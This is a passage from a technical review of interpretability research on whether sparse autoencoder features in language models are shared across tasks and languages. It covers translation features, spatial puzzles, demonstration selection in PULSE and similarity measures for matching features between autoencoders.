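| Arabic | 40.52 | 42.02 | 42.48% | 29.47% |

The feature improved all three pairs that were not used to select it. Wu and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the larger Gemma 2 9B but not for Llama models.

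Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B with four combinations of source, target and instruction language. In each model, 22 features met the selection criteria in all four combinations. The smallest set of features selected for any one combination in Gemma 2 had 42 features, so its overlap coefficient with each of the other sets was at least 22/42, or 0.52.

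Yet Nguyen and colleagues found only one feature per model that clearly improved translation when doubled and harmed it when ablated. The Gemma 2 feature did both in all 23 language settings tested, with gains of 1.00 to 7.46 COMET points. The Gemma 3 feature did both in every setting except Arabic to English with Arabic instructions. A feature can therefore appear in several task sets but contribute little to those tasks.

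Still, "one of 22" is too strict a count of the features that matter. These are the ranges over the four original settings, in COMET points:

| Feature | Doubled | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, no. 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

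Nguyen and colleagues single out the first two features. Feature 11066 and five other Gemma 3 features show the same pattern on a smaller scale, so the boundary in that model is not sharp. Ablating feature 273 does far more damage than ablating either chosen feature, but doubling it is also harmful. The model may need it at its usual strength for translation, or for producing coherent text of any kind.

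Attention heads also show a parallel to the combination of a general translation feature with language features. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied 20 translation directions in several model families. The heads that set the target language were mostly different from those that preserved the meaning. The top 5% of each had an IoU of 0.13, compared with about 0.03 for random sets of that size, so the two groups are not fully separate. The signal for preserving meaning also worked in other translation directions with little loss of quality.

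### Beyond one-word mappings

All 23 tasks require a short answer that depends on a single fixed rule, the setting where task vectors work best. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares task vectors with ordinary few-shot prompts on mappings that run in both directions. A task vector reached 91% accuracy at changing lower-case letters to capitals and 99% at the reverse. When the task included both directions, its accuracy fell to 55%, while the few-shot prompt still reached 100%. The model can evidently follow rules that a single added vector doesn't capture, and features extracted from such a vector wouldn't capture them either.

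The features may also depend on the style of prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that task vectors built from examples and from instructions rely on mostly different attention heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identified another group of heads, whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for examples and instructions. But a shared head's output can vary with the task. One head in Llama 3.1 8B produced words like "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. An SAE feature has a single decoder direction, so it can't change its output in this way.

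Kharlapenko and colleagues traced the link from task detection to task execution only in Gemma 1 2B. They used gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and converted them to JumpReLU SAEs after training. It is unclear whether SAEs of other architectures would also have a general translation feature.

Their account also assumes that the model recognises a task it already knows. Translation and antonyms are common in ordinary text, so an SAE has many chances to learn features for them. If a prompt uses an arbitrary rule invented for it, like the labels in the word content task, the model would have to work out the mapping from the examples. There may be no execution feature for it to activate, because the SAE would not have seen that rule in training.

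## Spatial-reasoning tasks and different languages

The prompt for a spatial puzzle, like the prompt for a copying task, contains everything the model needs. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, published in March 2026, compared the features a model uses for three families of spatial puzzle in English, Chinese and Arabic. It found limited overlap between the families. The overlap between languages depended on the method used to rank the features.

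### Three families of puzzle

Relational puzzles give facts such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A", and the model must work out where one object is relative to another. Orientation puzzles give a starting direction and a series of turns. Program puzzles give a series of moves, rotations and reflections starting from the point (0, 0, 0), and the model must find the final position. Every question has four options, and the model must answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Each puzzle family has 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples per language.

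The researchers tested two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and one of Llama 3 8B. Llama scored 0% to 4% on every family, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the required format.

To find where a model represents positions and directions, the researchers trained linear probes, which predict these values from the activations at one layer. They scored each probe by its R², the share of variation it explains, where zero is no better than always guessing the average. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen, in the order English, Chinese, Arabic:

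| Family | Accuracy | Best R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 49%, 47.5%, 31% | 0.37, 0.24, 0.26 | 19, 19, 20 |
| Orientation | 28%, 28%, 26% | About 0 in all three | 9, 0, 0 |
| Program | 62%, 52.5%, 57.5% | 0.40, 0.46, 0.42 | 20, 20, 20 |

They then trained ReLU SAEs at the best layer for each family. This choice means little for orientation, because the probes explained almost nothing at any layer.

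Typically, 3% to 5% of the features were spatially selective, responding for example to a compass direction or a range of coordinates. The overlap between task families was 12% to 18%, which the researchers take as a sign that different spatial computations use largely distinct features.

Ablating the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on program puzzles and 29% on orientation puzzles, while ablating control features had a negligible effect. The 29% can't be percentage points, because no model got more than 28% of the orientation questions right. If it means 29% of the original accuracy, Qwen fell from roughly chance (28%) to slightly below it (about 20%) in English, which is poor evidence that the features help the model keep track of direction.

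### Problems with the overlap between families

The study doesn't give a formula for overlap. If two families had 4,000 features each, an overlap of 0.15 would mean about 1,040 shared features if measured as IoU, or 600 if measured as an overlap coefficient. The study also doesn't specify how selective a feature had to be to count as spatial, or which pairs of families had the highest and lowest overlap.

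A more serious problem is that the families seem to have had separate SAEs. The study gives the training time for "one layer, one task" and reports reconstruction quality separately for all nine combinations of family and language. In English, the best layers for Qwen were 19, 9 and 20. Feature numbers don't correspond between separate SAEs, so the researchers would have needed to match features by similarity, but they don't describe doing so.

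If the researchers compared features by index number, the overlap should have been close to chance. If 4% of each SAE's 114,688 features were selective, about 4% of the selective features in one SAE would share an index with a selective feature in another. The reported overlap is higher, so the researchers may have matched the features first or used one SAE for several families. The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights and changed little enough in training that their indices still partly corresponded.

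The training setup could also have reduced the overlap. Each SAE was trained on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, or about three per feature, while the SAEs that Hoang and colleagues used had more than 7,000 per feature. The training text also came only from the puzzles. If each family had its own SAE, the orientation SAE was unlikely to learn features for coordinates, and the program-puzzle SAE was unlikely to learn features for turns. Their features could differ even if the model handled both families the same way.

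In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) compared separate SAEs without matching their features. They trained one SAE at each of six stages in the training of a Japanese–English model, sorted each SAE's features by the language of the texts that activated them most, and compared the proportions. Mixed-language features were common at the start, became rarer, and later increased again. The early ones responded to seemingly random fragments, while later ones had consistent meanings, such as the definition of a term. A feature can therefore be active in two languages without representing anything the languages have in common.

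### Ranking by frequency and by attribution

The spatial study compared features between languages using two rankings. The features overlapped partially when ranked by how often they fire, and substantially less when ranked by attribution. The study reports no numbers for either overlap. Its attribution score is a feature's activation times the gradient of the output, but the study doesn't specify whether that output is the probe's prediction or the model's answer.

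This invented example shows how the two rankings can select different features from the same data. All six features belong to one SAE:

| The feature responds to | Active in English | Active in Arabic | Attribution in English | Attribution in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of options | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The end of a question | 95% | 95% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Left–right position | 60% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
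| English direction words | 50% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Arabic direction words | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Arabic word endings | 0% | 45% | 0 | 0.7 |

The three most frequent features are the same in English and Arabic, so their IoU is 1. When features are ranked by attribution, the English top three are left–right position, English direction words and the end of a question. The Arabic top three are Arabic direction words, Arabic word endings and left–right position. Only left–right position is in both sets, out of five distinct features, so the IoU is 0.2.

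In this example, frequency exaggerates the sharing because two of the three features only reflect the format of the puzzles. But the left–right feature influences the answer in both languages, so the low IoU by attribution doesn't mean that they use separate mechanisms.

Attribution rankings can also differ because the scores are noisy. The gradient depends on the rest of the prompt, and small changes can reorder features with similar scores. To measure this noise, the researchers could have split the English prompts in half and compared the top features from each half. Noise is a particular concern for orientation, where the model was close to guessing.

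Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that features from a single dictionary can be active in several languages without being among the most influential in each. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. Each of its features reads the input to one MLP block and helps reconstruct the output of that block and later ones. Of 27 features in the groups they labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential on all three.

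Even so, the three languages shared a mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. They had to add the synonym features at six times their normal strength, but the swap began to work at a similar strength in all three languages.

Overlap can also be high when features are selected by attribution. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained one gated SAE at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and another at the middle layer of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, they trained a probe and selected the 32 features with the most influence on its prediction. For the same concept, the IoU across languages was as high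 as 0.5. Two sets of 32 with that IoU share about 21 features. One feature was in the top 32 for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Ablating all features in the top 32 for at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61% in Llama. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it nearly as much, to 64%. These scores measure influence on a probe, but Brinkmann and colleagues also used single multilingual features to change the gender, number or tense of the model's translations.

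The average overlap between different concepts was 13.9%, about the same as between the spatial families. The overlap was 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which many languages mark with the same word ending. Moderate overlap between families of puzzles could likewise come from how the prompts express them.

Features that activate often aren't necessarily shared across languages either. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found that most of the high-frequency features in their transcoders were specific to one language. A few were active on 50% to 100% of that language's tokens. Ranking features by frequency would put these near the top and make the languages look more separate.

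### Language-specific and shared features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (July 2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues searched for both kinds of feature in Llama 3.2 1B, using TopK SAEs on the MLP outputs of all 16 layers. They considered only features that, in at least one of 15 languages, were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active less than half as often in every other language.

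The search found 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones, out of about two million. It covered only dense features, so the near-even split does not mean that half of the model's features are language-specific. The counts also depend on the cut-off. A feature active on 20% of English tokens would count as specific to English if it were active on 9% of French tokens, but as shared if it were active on 11%.

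Suppressing one language's features mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language, while suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages made it worse in every language. At the strongest setting, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 10% in English and 26% in Bulgarian.

The same kind of comparison can give very different results depending on the selection rule. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to select features associated with particular languages. They compared the features selected for text in its usual script with those selected for the same text in Latin letters. For languages not usually written in Latin letters, the IoU between the two sets of features was typically below 0.3.

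Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared all the features active at the end of a sentence in Gemma 3 27B. The sets of active features for Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin letters had an average IoU of 0.73. Verma and colleagues' rule excludes features that are about equally active in all languages, which are probably the most likely to stay active when the script changes. Serbian is also commonly written in both scripts, while models are trained on much less Hindi or Chinese in Latin letters.

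Karne's other comparisons help to show how much overlap to expect. They cover 300 sentences, with one JumpReLU SAE at each of the model's 62 layers:

| Texts compared | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian translations | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

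Two English sentences with the same meaning have an IoU of only 0.63. The IoU of 0.39 between English and Russian is therefore about halfway between the level for unrelated sentences and this realistic maximum. The spatial study includes no comparable measurement within one language.

Features shared by two languages may not be shared by a third. Karne examined features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had labels describing its content. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase.

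### Where sharing is greatest

Lindsey and colleagues measured feature sharing between languages at each layer, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they recorded the features active anywhere in each version of a paragraph and calculated the IoU of the two sets, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Sharing was highest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end of the model. This is consistent with early layers converting words into more general meanings and late layers converting those meanings back into words.

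Larger models may share more features between languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion that a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

Longer texts activate more features, which can raise the IoU even if meaning plays no part. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal report of early results, confirmed that the IoU rose with length. To find out why, the researchers compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then only the last. The last sentences usually had a higher IoU, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences tended to have a lower IoU than the first. Both results suggest that the IoU rises because the model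 builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, not just because stray activations accumulate.

Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they trained themselves on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_l p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences on which the feature is active. The score is zero if all of these sequences are in one language and highest if they are evenly divided among the languages. In 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. A four-layer model did not, so the pattern may require a minimum number of layers.

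The layers where languages share the most features vary between studies. Karne found the highest English–Russian IoU, 0.57, in the lower-middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues found that features shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while language-specific features were mostly in the middle to late layers. Their SAEs took MLP outputs as input and their rule selected only dense features, so some difference is unsurprising.

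### Whether the spatial tasks use separate mechanisms

The choice of layer could therefore explain some of the low overlap between languages in the spatial study. Most of the SAEs for relational and program puzzles were at layers 19 and 20 of Qwen's 28 layers, probably past the point where languages share the most features. For the orientation task, the best layer was 9 in English but 0 in Chinese and Arabic. If the researchers used those layers, they compared Chinese and Arabic features that mostly reflect individual words with English features from much later in the network.

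The low overlap between families is not good evidence of separate mechanisms either, because the study doesn't explain how it compared features from what seem to be different SAEs. The model may still use separate mechanisms. It did much better on program puzzles than on orientation puzzles, and many of its mistakes on program puzzles were purely arithmetical, so it may have solved some of those puzzles by doing arithmetic without representing space.

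A better test would use one SAE at one layer, trained on ordinary text as well as all three task families in all three languages. Researchers could then compare feature sets of equal size under both rankings, and ablate the features selected for relational puzzles while the model solves program puzzles. Testing orientation tasks this way would require a model that can solve them.

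## Features that predict useful demonstrations across datasets

*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses features from one SAE at one layer to predict which demonstrations, the solved examples placed in a prompt, will help the model answer a new question. It selects 1,024 features for each of four text-classification datasets. The choice of demonstrations affects accuracy. Gemma-2-2B averaged 67% with four random demonstrations and 75% with the best existing selection method tested in the paper.

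In AGNews, the model sorts news stories into four topics. In REST14 and LAP14, it classifies a review as positive, negative or neutral about one aspect of a restaurant or laptop, such as the service or the battery. In EMOC, it identifies the emotion in a short dialogue. The SAE comes from Google's Gemma Scope collection and is applied to the residual stream at layer 12, with 16,384 features and an L0 of 82. Hao and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other kinds of task, but compared feature sets only between these four datasets in Gemma.

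### Scoring demonstrations and features

For a query $q$ and a set of demonstrations $E$, Hao and colleagues first measure how strongly the model prefers the correct label $y^*$ to the most likely wrong one:

$$G(q, E) = \log p(y^* \mid E, q) - \max_{y \neq y^*} \log p(y \mid E, q)$$

The utility of the demonstrations is the improvement over a prompt with none:

$$U(q, E) = G(q, E) - G(q, \varnothing)$$

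Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to both the correct label and the most likely incorrect label without demonstrations. With demonstrations, these probabilities become 0.6 and 0.3. The utility is then $\log(0.6/0.3) - \log(0.4/0.4)$, or about 0.69.

To find features that track utility, the researchers took 64 labeled queries from a dataset's training data and drew 32 random demonstration sets for each. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens of each prompt. Then they compared every pair of demonstration sets for the same query, which gives 496 pairs per query and $P = 31{,}744$ in total. Feature $j$ gets the score

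$$S_j = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum \Delta U\,\Delta A_j}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\Delta A_j) + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\Delta U$ and $\Delta A_j$ are the differences in utility and activation within a pair, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Comparing sets for the same query keeps easy and hard queries from distorting the score. Because of the division, the features in a dataset rank almost exactly as they would by the correlation between $\Delta A_j$ and $\Delta U$.

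The predictor keeps the 512 highest positive scores and the 512 most negative scores as weights and sets all others to zero. A positive weight means the feature tends to be more active in prompts with more helpful demonstrations. This rule always selects 1,024 features, no matter how many are related to utility.

Together, the weights help select demonstrations for new queries. When Hao and colleagues used them to choose among ready-made sets of four demonstrations, Gemma's accuracy averaged 76.3%, compared with 73.0% when they chose by overall similarity in SAE features and 69.9% when they chose at random.

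### Overlap between the datasets

Two random sets of 1,024 features would share $1{,}024^2/16{,}384 = 64$ on average, for an IoU of 0.03. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) describes a measure that corrects for this chance overlap. For sets of this size, the measure is $(s - 64)/(1{,}024 - 64)$, where $s$ is the number of shared features, so it equals 0 at chance and 1 for identical sets.

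| Datasets | Shared features | IoU | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST14, LAP14 | 207 | 0.112 | 0.15 |
| EMOC, REST14 | 140 | 0.073 | 0.08 |
| EMOC, LAP14 | 95 | 0.049 | 0.03 |
| AGNews, EMOC | 94 | 0.048 | 0.03 |
| AGNews, REST14 | 90 | 0.046 | 0.03 |
| AGNews, LAP14 | 87 | 0.044 | 0.02 |

All six pairs share more than the 64 features expected by chance, and the lowest count, 87, is about three standard deviations above 64. But this baseline assumes that every feature could have been selected, while a feature that never fires on a dataset's prompts scores zero. If only about 8,800 features were eligible, random sets would share 119 on average, which is also the average of the six observed counts.

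The two review datasets, REST14 and LAP14, share more than twice as many features as AGNews and LAP14 do, and a smaller pool would not explain the difference. REST14 and LAP14 use the same kind of question and the same layout, with the word "Aspect" followed by the thing under review. Some of the 207 features may respond to that layout.

### Signs and coin flips

Hao and colleagues also checked whether a shared feature has the same sign in every dataset for which it was selected. If signs were coin flips, a feature in $k$ datasets would have mixed signs with probability $1 - 2^{1-k}$. This baseline is fair because each dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative weights.

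| Datasets that selected the feature | Number of features | Mixed signs | Mixed signs from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 497 | 44.1% | 50% |
| Three | 64 | 60.9% | 75% |
| Four | 4 | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The rise from 44.1% to 75.0% would occur even if signs were random, because a feature with more signs has more chances for one to differ. The rise is therefore not evidence that the most widely shared features depend most on the task. The trend disappears when datasets are compared two at a time, with signs agreeing in 56% of comparisons for features in two datasets and 59% for those in three.

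The signs therefore agree slightly more often than they would by chance. Assuming the features are independent, the number with mixed signs is about 2.6 standard deviations below what chance predicts, both for features in two datasets and for features in three. If some features had a fixed sign and the rest had random signs, the fixed ones would make up about 12% of the features in two datasets and 19% of those in three.

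Hao and colleagues conclude that no single direction of usefulness holds for every task. The results support this, since such a direction would give nearly every shared feature a consistent sign across tasks. The results don't show that features systematically reverse their role between tasks, which would make mixed signs more common than expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because a feature selected by accident gets a random sign. With all 16,384 features eligible, random selection would put about 337 features in exactly two of the four sets, and about 169 of these would have mixed signs. Of the other 160 features, 50 would have mixed signs, or 31% instead of 44%.

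A feature could have the same effect in two datasets even if its weight really does change sign between them. Feature 5435 has a negative weight in EMOC, where its strongest example contains "feeling great", and a positive weight in REST14, where its strongest example describes an owner who "always has a smile". About 60% of REST14's training examples are positive, but only 12% of EMOC's are happy. If cheerful demonstrations push the model toward cheerful labels, they would help with most restaurant reviews and hurt with most dialogues. The sign of the feature's weight would then depend on how common each label is.

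### Using one dataset's features on another

Scoring every possible set of four demonstrations from a pool of about 2,000 would take far too long, so Hao and colleagues encode the query and each candidate demonstration separately. They then multiply the feature activations by the absolute values of the weights and measure how similar each candidate's result is to the query's. This weighted similarity makes up 70% of the final score, and ordinary similarity in SAE features makes up the other 30%.

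They then chose demonstrations for each dataset with weights from the others. The table gives Gemma's percent accuracy with four demonstrations:

| Tested on | AGNews weights | REST14 weights | LAP14 weights | EMOC weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 85.9 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| REST14 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 75.6 |
| LAP14 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
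| EMOC | 60.9 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

Weights from another dataset gave an average accuracy of 76.05%, only 1.29 points below the average for a dataset's own weights. Combining the features from all three other datasets gave 76.71%.

Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret, because accuracy on LAP14 ranged from 77.3% to 82.1% when Hao and colleagues refitted the weights with new random samples from the same dataset. The clearest failure is the transfer from AGNews to EMOC, with a drop of 7.4 points. High overlap doesn't guarantee good transfer. LAP14 weights worked better on REST14 than REST14's own weights did, but REST14 weights were the worst choice for LAP14.

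Transfer can succeed despite small overlap partly because the choice of features seems to matter little to this retrieval method. When the score excluded ordinary SAE similarity, the selected features gave 73.5% accuracy and random features gave 72.1%. Ordinary similarity alone gave 74.7%. When the score combined both, as it usually does, keeping between 256 and 4,096 features of each sign changed average accuracy by only about one point, even though the largest setting covers half the dictionary.

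Good transfer is therefore weak evidence that the datasets depend on the same features. Putting random features into the combined score as well would be a useful control. The transfer results also can't show whether signs carry over, because the method uses only absolute values. Ranking complete demonstration sets for one dataset with the signed weights from another would test that.

Cancer researchers have found a similar pattern in gene lists used to predict how breast cancer will progress. *Cell cycle correlated genes dictate the prognostic power* describes a comparison of five such lists. Four predicted about equally well despite sharing almost no genes. One proposed explanation is that the lists use different genes to measure the same biological process. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published lists with random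 lists of the same size. Eleven were more weakly associated with outcome than the median random list, and only 18 were more strongly associated with it than 95% of random lists. If many genes carry the same signal, almost any long list will pick it up.

### Arbitrary choices among correlated features

A sparsity penalty can also lower overlap, because it selects arbitrarily among nearly interchangeable features. Faletto and Bien (2022) proved this in *Cluster Stability Selection* for a simple case of the lasso, which penalizes the sum of a linear predictor's absolute weights. When two equally good, slightly noisy measurements of one hidden variable are available and there is enough data, the lasso is equally likely to select either one.

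Suppose two tasks depend on exactly the same information, but each piece of it is available from $q$ interchangeable features. If the fit picks one feature per piece at random for each task, the expected overlap coefficient is $1/q$, and the IoU is about

$$\frac{1/q}{2 - 1/q} = \frac{1}{2q - 1}$$

With five interchangeable features, the IoU is 0.11, about the same as for REST14 and LAP14. An IoU that low could therefore occur even if the tasks did not differ.

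This explanation doesn't fit PULSE well, because Hao and colleagues score each feature separately instead of fitting them together. Two identical features get identical scores, so both are selected or both are rejected, unless they tie at the cut-off. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2008) analyzes this family of methods for linear regression. PULSE can instead select an unimportant feature because it correlates with an important one. For example, Hao and colleagues warn that prompt length may affect their averaged activations. If it does, features that track length could enter several sets and raise the overlap.

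Redundancy could still lower the overlap in PULSE in other ways. If many features have nearly equal scores, small differences between samples determine which reach the top 512. The SAE might also have separate features for praise of food and praise of laptops. Each would be selected only in its own dataset, even if later layers used both in the same way.

The lasso explanation is more relevant to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which did fit predictors with this kind of penalty. The predictors used the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B's last-layer activation, rather than SAE features, to predict whether the model's answer was correct. For most pairs of the seven datasets, the selected dimensions overlapped by less than 15%. The overlap was above 30% for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general-knowledge questions, and predictors also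 transferred well between them.

An arbitrary choice among interchangeable inputs can't easily explain Azizian and colleagues' results, because predictors that differed only in that way should still have worked on other datasets, and most performed much worse. They also trained predictors with a penalty on squared weights, which tends to spread weight over correlated inputs, and most pairs of these predictors had a cosine similarity below 0.5. It is too strong to call them nearly orthogonal, as Azizian and colleagues do. Random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would still suggest that the tasks have something in common.

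A search on one dataset can also miss features that would work on another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for Gemma 2 features that predict whether a question can be answered from the given text. The best features from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, transferred inconsistently to other datasets. At layer 20, the search on SQuAD missed other features that worked well for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities.

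### Telling the explanations apart

A first test is to select features twice from the same dataset, with different queries and demonstrations each time. Hao and colleagues refitted their weights with three random seeds, but they report only accuracy, not how many features the fits shared. If two fits on REST14 shared only about 200 features, we could not expect REST14 to overlap more with LAP14 than it does, but if they shared 900, the difference between the datasets would be real. The signs should also almost always agree between two fits on the same dataset, unless many of them are noise.

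This test can reveal unstable selection but not whether the features that changed were interchangeable. For that, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, offer a measure that gives credit for correlated features. Each feature's activations on a common collection of prompts form a vector, and each feature set spans a space of such vectors. The similarity of two sets is

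$$\tau(A, B) = \text{trace}(P_A P_B)$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ project onto the two spaces. If all the features are uncorrelated, this equals the number of shared features. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two pairs of genes have no gene in common, but each gene has a close counterpart in the other pair, with correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. If the genes are otherwise uncorrelated, the similarity is $0.974^2 + 0.994^2$, or about 1.94 out of a possible 2.

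Using this measure on PULSE would require many prompts from both datasets. With only 2,048 prompts, two unrelated sets of 1,024 features would have a similarity of about 512, because each would span half the available space. With enough prompts, the feature sets for REST14 and LAP14 should be about as similar as those from two fits on REST14 if they differ only because of arbitrary choice among correlated features. They should be clearly less similar if the datasets depend on different information.

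Separate features for praise of food and praise of laptops would still look different on this measure, because they are active on different texts. To test whether the model uses them the same way, a researcher could suppress the laptop feature in a laptop review, add the food feature at a similar strength, and check whether the model gives the same label. Hao and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

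## Deciding whether two autoencoders share a feature

Features with the same number in two SAEs are usually unrelated, because an SAE works equally well with its features in any order. SAEs that start from the same random weights may be an exception. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably makes their features easier to match than those of independently trained SAEs.

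For other SAEs, the number of shared features can depend heavily on the similarity measure, the matching method and the threshold.

### Same direction, same trigger, same effect

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of similarity. Let feature $j$ belong to one SAE and feature $k$ to another, where both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model and have unit-length decoder directions.

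**Decoder cosine similarity** compares the directions that the two features add to the reconstruction:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

Cosine similarity between two features depends only on the SAEs' weights, so it takes little compute. A high similarity is also unlikely to arise by chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

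**Activation similarity** compares the tokens on which the features are active, and how strongly:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

The averages run over the tokens of some chosen text. The result is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their activations are proportional on every token.

**Causal similarity** compares what happens to the model's output when each feature is ablated. If $F$ stands for the rest of the model, which turns an activation into logits, ablating feature $j$ has the effect

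$$\Delta_j(x) = F\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x)$$

and the similarity is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_k\|^2}}$$

This is the most expensive measure, because the later layers have to run again for every feature.

If the later layers act like a fixed matrix $J$, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. Two features that are rarely active together therefore can't have very similar effects overall, whatever their directions. Features with nearly identical directions can also have different effects. For example, suppose $d_j$ is proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $d_k$ to $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$ is 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to $v$, the two features push the output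 in opposite directions.

### Disagreement despite perfect reconstruction

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose every activation is $zg$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ is a positive number that varies between tokens. Both SAEs have the same two features, and both features have decoder direction $g$. The first is active when $z$ is at most 2, and the second when $z$ is above 2:

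| $z$ | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first feature of one SAE and the second feature of the other have a decoder cosine of 1 but an activation similarity of 0. Matching by direction could easily pair them, because the two features have the same direction.

In the opposite case, two perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$ always occur together, so every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$. One feature adds $zg_1$ and the other adds $zg_2$. Their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

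The definitions allow both examples, but training is unlikely to produce either. None of the usual encoders could switch the first feature off as $z$ rises past 2. In the opposite case, one feature along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace the two, and training for sparsity would favour that.

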